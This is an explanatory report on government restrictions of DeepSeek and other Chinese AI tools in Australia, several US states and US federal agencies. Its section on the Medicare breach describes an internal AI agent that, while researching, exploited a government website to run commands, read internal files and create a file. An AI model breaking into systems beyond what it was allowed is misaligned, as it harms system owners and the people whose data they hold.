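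The Act's ordinary duties affect more companies. Operators of certain assets, such as power stations, water utilities and designated hospitals, must keep a written risk management programme and report on it every year. The programme must address supply chain hazards, including interference through a supplier and misuse of a supplier's access to the company's systems.

These duties don't name any country or product. An electricity company could let its marketing staff use DeepSeek if it had assessed the risk and could explain its decision. Letting control room engineers use it would be very hard to defend, especially after the government's briefing. Taiwan's ministries, by contrast, can by law prohibit a dangerous product across an industry.

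### Judging other foreign suppliers

Agencies must also assess foreign suppliers that are not named in any direction. A PSPF direction of July 2024 requires them to look for signs of "foreign ownership, control or influence" when they buy or maintain technology, then to manage and report the risk. The Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* lists this direction alongside an order to take stock of vulnerable technology. The stocktake covered internet-facing systems and was to take 12 months (Hendry, 2024, *Federal agencies ordered to ‘stocktake’ technology assets*).

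Ownership is only part of the test. A supplier might have Australian shareholders but depend on engineers abroad who can log in to its systems, or a foreign law might oblige it to help an intelligence service. These risks do not automatically exclude the supplier, and the agency might still buy the product but keep sensitive data away from it.

DeepSeek would clearly do badly on this test. An American chatbot would also show signs of foreign control because of the CLOUD Act, but an agency would probably accept that risk. Since January 2024, an agreement between Australia and the United States has set rules for requests from each country's police to the other's technology companies.

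Startup Daily (2025) reported that Foster told a Senate hearing the DeepSeek and Kaspersky bans built on the earlier directions. The 2024 direction leaves the judgement to each agency, while the bans apply one central decision to all of them. A central decision is quicker and more consistent, and small agencies rarely have anyone who can investigate a foreign company's ownership.

In October 2025 Foster brought the bans together in a new direction, which requires agencies to follow the Commonwealth Technology Standard and its "deny list" of products. Agencies had until 31 October to remove everything on the list and must also remove later additions, according to Cyber Daily's *Home Affairs updates Protective Security Policy Framework* (2025). At that point the department had publicly named TikTok, DeepSeek and Kaspersky. Home Affairs can now ban another chatbot by adding it to the list.

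From 2 February 2026 agencies also had to have a policy on whether to share their risk assessments through Home Affairs, and a process for authorising the apps and web services that the standard covers. Suppliers had complained about repeating the same security vetting for each agency, according to iTnews' *Home Affairs streamlines risk vetting for gov tech suppliers*. Sharing should especially help with AI tools, because a large department could test a chatbot properly and a small agency could use the results. But agencies only have to "consider" sharing, so the benefit depends on how many choose to share.

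### Other public chatbots

Federal staff may use other public AI tools, such as ChatGPT, with routine information. The Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Policy Advisories under the PSPF* include an October 2025 advisory on using generative AI with "OFFICIAL" information, the label for ordinary government work. The levels above it are "OFFICIAL: Sensitive" and then the security classifications, from PROTECTED to TOP SECRET. In its staff guidance, the Digital Transformation Agency, which advises departments on technology, limits public chatbots to OFFICIAL information and tells staff not to enter personal information.

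An Australian clerk could therefore paste a tourist brochure into ChatGPT for translation if the agency allowed it, but not a resident's letter about a medical complaint. This is close to South Korea's system of data classes, except that an Australian clerk may not use DeepSeek's website even for the brochure. A ban on all uses does little to protect the brochure, which is already public, but it is easier to enforce than a ban that depends on the document, and it also stops the app from collecting details about the clerk's device.

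### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Someone had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then took both public and non-public data from the Medicare site, which Services Australia runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

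The agent found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or login details. Three other government systems may also have been affected, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026).

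The Australian government learned of the breach almost 12 weeks later. Emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November 2026 show how slowly the news travelled:

- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team records the incident, after a review of billions of past agent runs.
- **10 September, 2.42 a.m.:** OpenAI emails Services Australia about a "security vulnerability", using an address for tip-offs from the public.
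- **11 September:** Services Australia's staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** They confirm that the vulnerability is real.
- **19 September:** The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the government's AI Safety Institute have been told, nine days after the email.

OpenAI caused most of the delay, including about four weeks between recording the incident and sending the email, but the government's warning system did not work well either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and later called the breach "completely unacceptable" while describing its direct effects as minor.

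*Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the official inquiry by the prime minister's department (PM&C), found OpenAI's disclosure inadequate in timing and method. It also found that the government had good procedures for dealing with malicious hackers but none suited to an incident like this one. Officials weren't sure whether this was a new kind of breach, so they did not consider its wider consequences early on.

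### The government's response

On 10 November 2026 the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator and mandatory safety and security rules. The regulator could penalise AI companies that broke the rules, refused independent checks of their models or failed to report cyber security incidents to the government quickly. The AI Safety Institute would do the testing, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

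The government also accepted the review's 18 recommendations. One is that agencies consider changes to the criminal law, including a new offence of "failure to prevent" harm. A company would commit this offence if its AI model did something harmful that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said there should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". Several Australian experts had called for OpenAI to be prosecuted. When a journalist asked whether the company had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly.

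The review recommends working more closely with leading AI companies as well as regulating them. It suggests exchanging staff with them and encouraging them to do research and training in Australia, partly to give the government more leverage. The measures announced in November did not include removing OpenAI's products from government devices.

### A rule aimed at one Chinese supplier

Neither the DeepSeek direction nor a similar ban on ChatGPT could have prevented the Medicare breach, because such rules control the tools that officials use. Nobody at Services Australia had to use OpenAI's agent for it to attack the agency's website. The breach is therefore poor evidence that Australia was wrong to ban DeepSeek, whose main risk is that officials will send it information.

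It does show how unevenly the government could respond to the two companies. In 2025 it removed a Chinese chatbot from its systems overnight because of what Beijing might do with the data. In 2026 an American company's agent actually entered a government server, and Australia still had to write the law that would make the company report such a thing promptly. Some of the difference is a matter of legal power, since a government needs no statute to control its own computers. But the foreign-ownership test also directs attention to a supplier's government, and OpenAI's agent did not act for any government. (Whether rules like these should treat allied suppliers differently is a more general question.)

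Ordinary security work is a better defence against this kind of attack. A 2026 PSPF advisory told agencies to fix old weaknesses because the newest AI models would find and exploit them faster. It added that agencies did not need those models to stay protected, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The flaw in the Medicare site was an ordinary weakness of this kind, and a human hacker or an agent built on any capable model, Chinese or American, might have found it.

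Supporters of the ban can fairly reply that OpenAI reported the breach, though late, and offered to brief the agency's security team. Australia could not count on a company that answers to the Chinese state to do the same. The planned reporting duty might apply to DeepSeek too, but Australia would probably have as much trouble enforcing it in Hangzhou as Italy has had enforcing its privacy order.

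## How do US states restrict Chinese AI tools?

In most US states that restrict Chinese AI tools, a governor or a state technology office bars staff from using certain tools on state equipment. Texas has one of the broadest rules. It bans the products of more than a dozen Chinese AI developers and applies to public universities and contractors as well as agencies. New York bans one company's app on the devices and networks that one state office manages.

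| State and instrument | Who must comply | What it covers | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas: governor's directive and list | State agencies, public universities, their contractors and anyone on their networks | Everything from the listed companies, including DeepSeek | An agency head may approve a legitimate use |
| New York: governor's ban | Users of devices and networks run by the state's technology office | The DeepSeek app | None announced |
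| Virginia: Executive Order 46 | Executive agencies, contractors on state equipment and anyone on state wifi | Any application DeepSeek develops | Public safety |
| Kansas: House Bill 2313 | State agencies and users of their networks | DeepSeek's models and any model a listed country controls | Law enforcement and cyber security investigations |
| Georgia: Senate Bill 104 (never passed) | State agencies, counties, cities and school districts | Any AI system from a Chinese developer or operator | None |

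The Texas plan, the Virginia order and the Kansas statute set no fines. A civil servant who breaks one of them would face discipline at work, as in Taiwan and Australia.

### The Texas list

The Texas list grew out of the TikTok ban that Governor Greg Abbott ordered in December 2022. The following month, the Office of the Texas Governor's *Model Security Plan for Prohibited Technologies* (2023) extended the ban to every product on a list that included ByteDance and Tencent, so their AI apps were banned before DeepSeek became widely known.

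Under the plan, employees and contractors may not do state business, including reading work email, on a personal phone that has a listed product on it. Agencies must also keep such phones off their networks.

Exceptions are easier to get than in Taiwan, where an agency must show that it has no alternative. In Texas, an agency head can approve a banned product for a law enforcement investigation or "other legitimate business uses", but must make the decision personally and report it to the state's Department of Information Resources (DIR). The device with the banned product should then stay off the state's ordinary networks.

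DIR added DeepSeek to the list on 31 January 2025 without saying whether the ban covered copies of the open-weight model. The Texas A&M University System assumed that it did. *Updated Prohibited Technology Guidance* (McLarty, 2025) required the system's members to block the app, the website and the downloaded model on their own equipment, and to forbid all three on personal devices that staff use for state business. A Texas A&M laboratory therefore needs an exception to run R1 on an offline computer, whereas an Australian government laboratory probably does not.

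McLarty's guidance also shows that Texas bans DeepSeek and TikTok under different legal authorities. A 2023 statute on social media apps covers TikTok, Lemon8 and RedNote. It allows fewer exceptions than the DeepSeek ban and binds cities and counties. The DeepSeek ban rests on a governor's directive that does not bind cities, so a Texas city can still let its staff use DeepSeek unless it has its own rule against it.

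Abbott announced a much larger extension on 26 January 2026. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Updates Texas' Prohibited Technologies List* (2026) names 26 additions, about half of them AI developers, including Alibaba, Baidu, Moonshot, Zhipu (Z.ai), MiniMax and StepFun. Until then, the list barred state employees from using DeepSeek but not Moonshot's Kimi, although the two raise much the same concerns about data. A list of names always has gaps like this, and Texas took almost a year to close this one.

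The other additions include the shopping services Temu and Shein, the television makers Hisense and TCL, and the home router maker TP-Link. Under the 2023 plan's wording, employees with Temu on a private phone could no longer read work email on that phone. Agencies may find the Temu restriction harder to enforce than the DeepSeek ban, because far more people shop on Temu than need a Chinese chatbot.

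*Prohibited Technologies* (2026), the Texas transport department's (TxDOT) version of the list, bans all products from the listed developers and their subsidiaries and affiliates. For Alibaba, that would include Qwen, a family of open-weight models that researchers and software firms often adapt. It is unclear from the list whether the ban still applies when an American firm fine-tunes Qwen and sells the result under its own name.

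### Who decides what goes on the list?

Until January 2026, DIR and the Texas Department of Public Safety jointly chose additions to the list and made recommendations to state leaders. In a letter of 20 January, Abbott put the Texas Cyber Command in charge. The legislature created this state agency in 2025 to defend Texas against cyber attacks. Abbott (2026) kept the two older agencies to help identify threats, and DIR still publishes the list.

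The governor's office said the 26 additions followed a threat assessment by the Cyber Command, but its announcement gave no findings about any individual company. The 2023 plan also has no procedure for a company to contest its listing. This matters more now that the list includes large consumer brands with many American customers.

Texas universities have a second list to follow. House Bill 127, a 2025 statute, bars them from signing or renewing contracts for testing, tutoring or other education software listed by the state's Higher Education Research Security Council. The council reviews education software from companies owned by a foreign adversary or headquartered in one, according to the Texas Higher Education Coordinating Board's page *Prohibited Software/Applications/Developers*. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu are on this list too.

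Some institutions add their own rules. Texas A&M System's *Prohibited Technology* (2026) forbids AI note-taking services in meetings that discuss non-public information, unless a contract protects the data. The rule also covers American services, and it probably protects confidentiality more than banning another Chinese tool would.

### New York and Virginia: one company

New York Governor Kathy Hochul announced a ban on DeepSeek on 10 February 2025. It forbids downloading the chatbot on state-managed devices and networks, according to NY1's *Hochul issues ban on DeepSeek AI on government devices, networks* (2025). In practice, this means the systems that the state's Office of Information Technology Services runs. The ban does not cover other Chinese chatbots.

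Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin signed a more detailed order the next day. *Banning the Use of DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence on State Government Technology* (2025) covers the DeepSeek app and any other application by the same company. Staff and contractors had one day to delete them from state devices, and agencies had a week to report that they had complied. The state's secretary of public safety can certify exceptions for public safety purposes, but there is no exception for research.

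The order is unusual in listing its evidence. Youngkin cited the exposed database, the unencrypted data from the iPhone app and Cisco's jailbreaking tests, all of which the press had covered in the previous two weeks. He also cited an Associated Press report that the app contained code that could send login details to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company. Only the jailbreaking result concerns the model itself rather than the app or DeepSeek's servers. The order's wording fits this evidence quite well, because it bans "applications" and does not clearly cover a downloaded model that someone runs in another company's software.

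Virginia's order covers contractors only when they use state equipment. A translation agency that used DeepSeek on its own computers to translate a state office's letters would not violate the order, though it might violate its contract. The Texas plan would cover the agency because it includes contractors who do state business on personal devices.

The order remained in place after Youngkin left office in January 2026. That November, his successor's administration still listed it among the state's AI rules, on the page for the *Commonwealth of Virginia Enterprise Architecture Standard (EA-225)* from VITA, the state's technology agency. The same page marks another order, number 30, as rescinded.

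### Kansas and Georgia: any Chinese developer?

Legislators in Kansas and Georgia wanted rules that would not go out of date when the next chatbot became popular, and Kansas succeeded. Its House passed House Bill 2313 by 95 votes to 27 on 7 March 2025, after the sponsor, Nick Hoheisel, removed a sentence from it. According to Startland News' *Kansas legislation banning DeepSeek passes to state Senate after swell of support* (2025), that sentence would have banned any application that lets users reach an "artificial intelligence platform of concern". Read literally, this would have included every web browser.

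The governor approved the bill on 8 April, and it took effect on 1 July 2025. The text in the Kansas Legislature's *Senate Substitute for House Bill No. 2313* (2025) bans two kinds of AI model from state devices and networks:

- DeepSeek, and any model that the Hangzhou company, its subsidiaries or its successors own or control
- any model that a "country of concern" controls, directly or indirectly

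The countries are China (including Hong Kong), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The statute expressly leaves out Taiwan. Agencies must also delete any accounts they have with a banned service.

Because the Kansas statute bans models rather than apps, it seems to cover R1 on an offline laptop and R1 on an American company's servers. The second part, on state control, is harder to apply. Alibaba is a Chinese company, but whether the Chinese state controls its models is a separate question. Some officials would consider every large Chinese company under indirect state control, while others would want evidence about the particular company. The statute does not appoint anyone to settle the question or keep a list, so agencies could reach different answers.

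The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 104* avoided this problem with a simpler test. It would have barred agencies from using an AI system on state equipment if the company that developed or deployed it was Chinese-owned or had its headquarters, main place of business or legal registration in China. Alibaba would clearly have failed this test. A Chinese company running an American model would also have failed, because the bill covered the deployer as well as the developer.

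Georgia's SB 104 never left its Senate committee. BillTrack50's *GA SB104*, a page on a legislation tracking site, lists the bill as having died on 2 April 2026.

In May 2025 Georgia Governor Brian Kemp signed House Bill 113, which requires the Georgia Technology Authority to keep a list of companies and products from countries that the US Commerce Department has designated as foreign adversaries. State agencies use the list when they decide what to buy, according to Capitol Beat's *Kemp signs bill targeting foreign adversaries* (2025). The law is not specifically about AI, but DeepSeek could go on the list because China is a designated adversary. The law would not necessarily stop an employee from using a free chatbot, since the agency buys nothing.

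Suppliers can face heavier penalties under purchasing laws than civil servants do under device bans. *Make foreign adversary bills smarter* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, describes the usual penalties in state bills of this kind. A company can lose its contract, be barred from new ones for several years, and be fined up to $250,000 or three times the contract's value. A software firm that hid a Chinese model inside a product might risk these penalties.

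### Universities, schools and local government

Banning DeepSeek is harder for university staff than for office clerks, because some university staff have good reasons to study it. New York's ban does not formally apply to the State University of New York (SUNY), but the university's leaders chose to follow it. SUNY directed its state-operated campuses to ban DeepSeek from their systems and strongly recommended that community colleges do the same.

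SUNY also told campuses to create an exception for research. A researcher needs written approval from the campus's head of research, who checks that the work requires DeepSeek, and from its security chief, who checks that it will not endanger the network. This seems sensible, and Virginia and Kansas could copy it. A political scientist at a Virginia public university currently has no obvious exception that would allow them to study DeepSeek's censorship on a university computer.

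Institutions can also extend state bans to more people. Zamer (2026) reports in *DeepSeek AI SUNY & state ban* that in January 2026 the University at Buffalo, a SUNY campus, told students as well as staff not to use DeepSeek on its networks. A student who used DeepSeek on a personal laptop over the campus network would therefore break a rule that began with state employees' devices.

In autumn 2025, Louisiana Governor Jeff Landry issued an executive order that bans public schools and colleges, as well as state agencies, from using free AI tools that hostile foreign governments create and operate, the Office of the Louisiana Governor announced. The ban is evidently meant to cover DeepSeek, which the order calls "a product of the Communist Chinese Party", although a literal reading would exclude DeepSeek because it is a private company.

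Another part of the Louisiana order, which may have more effect, requires agencies to get approval from the state's chief information officer before they use any AI technology. Agencies also could not sign new AI contracts until the state had security policies in place, The Center Square reported. The approval rule also covers tools such as ChatGPT. *Understanding the State Government's Use of AI Executive Order*, from the Pelican Institute, a Louisiana think tank, explains that Landry added the rule in an amended version of the order. Agencies outside the state technology office's authority get approval from their own heads.

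Local governments mostly remain free to decide whether to use Chinese AI tools. The Kansas statute covers only state bodies, and Virginia's order is mandatory only for the executive branch. Georgia's failed bill would have gone further by including counties, cities and school districts. There is some evidence that this gap matters. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in 2022 that nearly 1,700 state and local bodies had bought equipment from Chinese companies that the federal government began to ban in 2018, according to ITIF. But the purchases ran from 2015 to 2021, so some came before any ban.

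### Power, water and hospitals

When Abbott announced the DeepSeek ban, he said Texas would not let the Chinese Communist Party "infiltrate" its critical infrastructure through AI. But his list applies to public bodies, not to private electricity companies.

An older Texas law, the Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act, does bind such companies. The state passed it in 2021 after a Chinese-owned company planned a wind farm near an Air Force base. Cross Timbers Gazette's *Texas passes Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act* described it as a defence against "hostile foreign actors" from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Businesses and government bodies may not make an agreement that gives a company from those countries direct or remote access to critical infrastructure, or control over it. The Act covers the electric grid, communications, water treatment, hazardous waste treatment and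 cyber security systems. It exempts access that a customer allows for product warranty and support.

DeepSeek is headquartered in China, so whether the Act applies depends on what access DeepSeek would get. If a water company's press officer used the chatbot to draft an announcement, the Act would probably not apply, because DeepSeek would receive some text but no access to the treatment plant. If the company connected an AI agent on DeepSeek's servers to its pump controls, it would very likely break the law. Running a copy of R1 on the company's own computers gives DeepSeek no access, so the Act does not address the risks in the model's weights.

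In 2025 Texas legislators considered *S.B. No. 1585*, which would have extended the ban on government contracts to some information and communications technology, with a civil penalty and a new criminal offence. It does not appear to have become law. The proposal suggests that its sponsors thought the 2021 Act did not cover ordinary software.

Louisiana's legislature passed an infrastructure bill in 2026 that covers sanctioned communications equipment and the cameras and laser sensors in transport systems, so it would not obviously apply to a chatbot. According to the Louisiana Legislature's *Digest of the Senate Bill as Returned to the Senate* (2026), the bill includes an exemption for utilities that already follow federal reliability or nuclear rules, and it bars the attorney general from enforcing the law before 29 November 2026.

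Kansas's DeepSeek statute also restricts Chinese AI tools in health care, almost incidentally. Its second half bars medical and research facilities that receive state money from using Chinese genetic sequencers or Chinese genetic analysis software, which it defines to include any computer program that analyses genetic data. A private hospital with a state grant could therefore use DeepSeek to write letters but probably not to interpret a patient's DNA test.

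### How many states have such rules?

The 2026 federal order applies to civilian federal agencies, according to KSL's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*, so it does not replace the states' own rules. In early 2025, members of Congress Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood had urged 47 governors to act. They presumably left out the governors of Texas, New York and Virginia, who had already acted.

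About 17 states had rules against DeepSeek by late 2025, though the total depends on what counts as a ban. StateTech's *These States Have Banned DeepSeek* (14 April 2025) included states that had publicly announced a ban on all government networks and devices. BGR's *These US States Have Outlawed DeepSeek*, apparently from that autumn, counted at least 17 states with "some form" of government ban. One was Pennsylvania, where only the Treasury had banned DeepSeek. Removing Pennsylvania and adding Louisiana, which BGR did not include, would leave the total unchanged. BGR also counted Georgia, presumably because of an administrative ban, since Senate Bill 104 had not passed.

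State rules vary widely. Oklahoma banned DeepSeek in March 2025 after its governor ordered a security review, Government Technology reported. Alabama banned DeepSeek and Manus, an AI agent from a company that began in China and later moved to Singapore.

### Objections in legislatures and courts

The state bans have met little organised opposition. At the Kansas hearing in February 2025, NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, testified against the bill, according to the Kansas Legislature's *HB 2313 Committee Minutes and Testimony*. State Armor, a group that campaigns for state laws against Chinese influence, testified for it.

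There seems to be no reported lawsuit against a state's DeepSeek ban, but a case over Texas's TikTok ban suggests how a court might rule on one. In 2023 a group of academics sued Texas because its device ban kept professors at public universities from studying and teaching about TikTok. A federal judge upheld the ban that December, finding it a reasonable way to protect state data and noting that professors could still use TikTok on personal devices that did not connect to state networks.

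Weeks earlier, another federal judge had blocked a Montana law that would have banned TikTok for everyone in the state, finding that it probably violated the right to free speech. A state that banned DeepSeek for all its residents would face the same objection. A researcher would probably have the strongest case against a device ban if it covered the offline model, which sends no state data to anyone.

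## What does the US federal order against DeepSeek require?

The federal order requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they already use. It also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", a phrase it does not define. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, issued the order on 24 July 2026, but the government did not publish it until October.

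The order covers only part of the federal government. A law that Congress passed in December 2025 covers the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, while Congress and the courts make their own rules for their staff. Private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek, as Yonhap's *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) noted, though companies face limits when working on federal contracts.

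### Agency rules in 2025

Before the order, each agency decided for itself whether to block DeepSeek. The Navy's standing rule on public AI programs would have barred sailors from using DeepSeek even if it had been made in the United States. NASA's January 2025 memo was specifically about DeepSeek and covered the agency's data, so an engineer could not paste NASA documents into the chatbot even on a home computer. The House of Representatives' notice also warned staff that attackers were already exploiting DeepSeek to spread malicious software.

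By March 2025, several bureaus of the Commerce Department had also banned DeepSeek on government devices, according to Reuters' *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*. Commerce administers the export controls that limit China's access to advanced AI chips, so Beijing might have been especially interested in what the department's staff asked a chatbot. Reuters could not establish how widely other agencies had done the same.

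This arrangement left gaps. A small agency with few security staff might have no rule, and a department that blocked the chatbot could still buy software with a DeepSeek model inside it.

### The December 2025 law

Congress put its first binding limits on DeepSeek in the defence authorisation act for 2026, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy. The president signed it on 18 December 2025. The Act directs the Defense Department to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or its owner, High-Flyer, from department systems. It also bars contractors from using that AI in their work for the department, with exceptions for purposes such as research.

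The intelligence provision is narrower. AGORA, a Georgetown University database of AI laws, summarises it as a ban on the DeepSeek application, and any successor application or service, on the intelligence agencies' national security systems. National security systems are computer systems the government uses for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified information. The director of national intelligence must write standards for removing the application, including from systems that contractors run. Agencies may make exceptions for national security and research if they take steps to reduce the risk.

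The intelligence provision concerns an application, so it isn't clear that it covers a copy of R1 on an agency's offline computer. The defence provision is easier to apply to a downloaded model because it concerns AI that DeepSeek developed, however someone runs it.

### How officials issue an exclusion and removal order

The order for civilian agencies rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Before this Act, the government dealt with risky suppliers one at a time, with a directive against Kaspersky and a purchasing law against Huawei. FASCSA created a procedure that officials can use against any supplier without further action by Congress.

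The Act set up the Federal Acquisition Security Council, whose members come from seven parts of the government, including the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the White House budget office, which chairs it. The procedure has six steps:

1. The council starts a review on its own initiative, at an agency's request, or after receiving credible information from outside the government.
2. It assesses the supplier. It considers who owns the company, which foreign laws bind it, what data and systems its products can reach, and whether agencies could reduce the risk in a milder way.
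3. If the council recommends an order, it notifies the supplier and shares as much of the evidence as national security allows. The supplier has 30 days to respond.
4. One of three officials decides. The homeland security secretary can issue orders for civilian agencies. The defence secretary can do so for the Pentagon and most national security systems, and the director of national intelligence for the intelligence agencies and the systems that hold the most closely guarded intelligence.
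5. The official notifies the supplier of the order and must review it at least once a year.
6. The supplier has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to overturn the order. The court can do so if the order is arbitrary, violates the Constitution or lacks support in the record. The government may show the judges classified evidence that the supplier never sees.

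On paper, this process protects a supplier better than the rules in Taiwan or Texas, where the government can restrict a Chinese company's products without hearing from it first. But the steps before an order are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether DeepSeek used its 30 days to respond. There seems to be no public report that the company went to court.

The first order came nearly seven years later, in September 2025, when the director of national intelligence used the power against Acronis, a Swiss company that makes backup and security software, according to Crowell & Moring's *Off the (Supply) Chain* (2025). That order applied only to the intelligence agencies' purchases and systems, so an ordinary civilian department could still buy Acronis software. The entry for Acronis in the government's contractor database, which the law firm's alert reproduces, lists little more than names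 and dates. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) explained the DeepSeek order more fully in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

### What Order 2026-01 requires

Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 applies to Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence, its affiliates and their products. According to *DeepSeek Order* (2026), an article on the AI-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, the file also lists a research company in Hangzhou and "DeepSeek AG".

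Agencies had to stop buying from these companies as soon as Mullin issued the order. Bot Mutiny reported that this includes removing DeepSeek from agencies' lists of approved products, suppliers' equipment lists and the online marketplaces where officials buy. Agencies also had to immediately remove DeepSeek's products, and third-party products built on its implementations, from their systems or ask for an exception.

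An agency that blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in 2025 would have had few apps left to delete. Finding out which of its software suppliers had used a DeepSeek model probably took more work.

To get an exception, an agency needs a "compelling justification", such as harm to a mission-critical function or a matter of national interest. It must also describe how it would reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that protects civilian networks, approves or rejects each request in writing. In Texas, by contrast, an agency head can approve an exception alone.

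The government's AI testers may need one of these exceptions. CAISI, part of the civilian Commerce Department, ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers and found that the models were easy to hijack. It could not test DeepSeek's next model this way unless CISA approved an exception or officials read the order narrowly. CAISI would have a strong case for an exception, because the government needs someone to examine the models it warns about.

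DHS encouraged agencies to monitor traffic in and out of their networks, keep more detailed logs and look for unusual activity until they had removed everything. These steps would help with the app or with a product that secretly sent questions to DeepSeek, but they would probably not reveal a local copy of the model.

The order excludes national security systems and the systems that hold the most closely guarded intelligence, because the homeland security secretary has no power over them. Together, the order and the December 2025 law cover most federal systems. A small gap may remain for classified networks at civilian departments outside the intelligence agencies, which would need an order from the defence secretary. This gap probably matters little in practice, because such networks are separate from the internet and administrators allow little outside software on them.

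### The reasons DHS gave

Mullin wrote that DeepSeek's models present "multiple threat vectors", according to *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026). Most are familiar concerns about data storage in China and the fingerprinting of users. Mullin added that China "could produce actionable intelligence" on Americans or government programmes from what officials and contractors type into the chatbot.

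DHS did not have to show that any of this had happened, because FASCSA lets officials act on a risk. The department's sources include DeepSeek's privacy policy, the House select committee's report and NowSecure's study of the iPhone app, and they support a ban on the app and the hosted service quite well.

They are much weaker support for a ban on the models. DHS warned that the models might contain malware, but The Stochastic Parrot found that the only research cited for this was a study of the iPhone app that did not examine the models' weights. CAISI's hijacking tests would have been better evidence, but the order's footnotes cite neither of CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek, according to the same article.

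Johnson also pointed out that some of the privacy concerns could apply to American models, so DHS's case against DeepSeek in particular depends on Chinese law.

### "Developed using DeepSeek implementations"

In software, an implementation usually means working code that puts a design into practice. DeepSeek has published its models' weights, the code that runs them and several tools for training and running large models, and "implementations" could mean any of these. The Stochastic Parrot searched the order's six pages and found neither a definition of the word nor any mention of "weights".

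| Product | Does the order cover it? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot that passes questions to DeepSeek's paid interface | Yes |
| A chatbot that a software firm built by fine-tuning R1, on the agency's own server | Very probably |
| The original R1, on an American cloud company's servers | Very probably |
| Another company's model, trained partly on DeepSeek's outputs | Unclear, because it contains none of DeepSeek's code or weights |
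| An American model that runs on software containing code DeepSeek published | Literally yes, but DHS probably did not mean this |
| A payroll program whose developers asked DeepSeek to find a bug | Perhaps literally, but almost certainly not what DHS meant |

The federal order is stricter on derived products than the rules in Taiwan and Australia. Those rules would probably allow an agency to use a local firm's help-desk chatbot built on R1 if it ran on the agency's own computers. A US federal museum would probably have to remove the same chatbot, even if the software firm was American and the chatbot never connected to the internet.

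DHS may have chosen a broad phrase to stop suppliers from relabelling DeepSeek's models. But a supplier that trains its model on text from many sources, including DeepSeek's chatbot, cannot tell from the order whether it may sell to an agency. Guidance from CISA could settle this fairly easily.

The order also names only one AI developer, DeepSeek. Johnson noted that Moonshot and Alibaba have worried security officials too. An agency could replace a product built on DeepSeek's R1 with one built on Alibaba's Qwen without breaking the order, though this would do little to reduce the risk.

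### Three months before publication

The order took effect in July, and agencies' time for requesting exceptions had run out before the public saw it:

- **24 July 2026:** The date of issue on the order's cover.
- **22 September:** The last day for requesting an exception, counting 60 days from 24 July.
- **19 October:** DHS files its notice with the Federal Register, and journalists report it.
- **20 October:** The Federal Register publishes the notice with the order attached.

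Johnson dates Mullin's letter 26 June, but EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) and Bot Mutiny both report 24 July, based on the document itself. Nagle's *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (2026) also describes it as a July order. The June date may refer to an earlier step in the procedure or be a mistake.

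Johnson also reported that agencies must request exceptions 60 days in advance. But the order, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, sets a deadline of "within 60 days of the issuance of this order". Bot Mutiny added that the notice does not specify how to count the 60 days. If DHS counted from publication rather than issuance, agencies would have until 19 December.

The delay mattered more to agencies' suppliers than to the agencies themselves, which were supposed to act on the order from July. A software firm that first read about the order in October could no longer ask its customer to apply for an exception, unless DHS calculated the deadline leniently.

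Associated Press' *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026) reported that China objected to the order the day it was published. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said Beijing opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" and would protect Chinese companies' rights. This is a reasonable complaint about the order's vaguest parts, such as the sentence on malware, but it is less convincing as a general objection because China also pushes its own government offices to replace foreign computers and software.

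### What suppliers must do

Companies that sell to the government follow these orders through a standard contract clause, FAR 52.204-30. (FAR is the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook.) The clause has been in use since December 2023, and an order from the homeland security secretary applies to civilian agencies' contracts. Under the clause, a supplier must:

- not provide the banned company's products or services to the government, or use them in its work on the contract
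- check the government's contractor database at least every three months for new orders
- make a "reasonable inquiry" if a new order might affect it
- report any banned product it finds within three business days, and follow up within ten more on what it has done about the problem
- put the same terms in its subcontracts, including those for ordinary commercial software

The ban on use goes further than a ban on sale. A translation agency working for a federal office breaks the clause if it runs the office's letters through DeepSeek, even though it delivers only a text file and no DeepSeek software. It may still use DeepSeek for its private customers.

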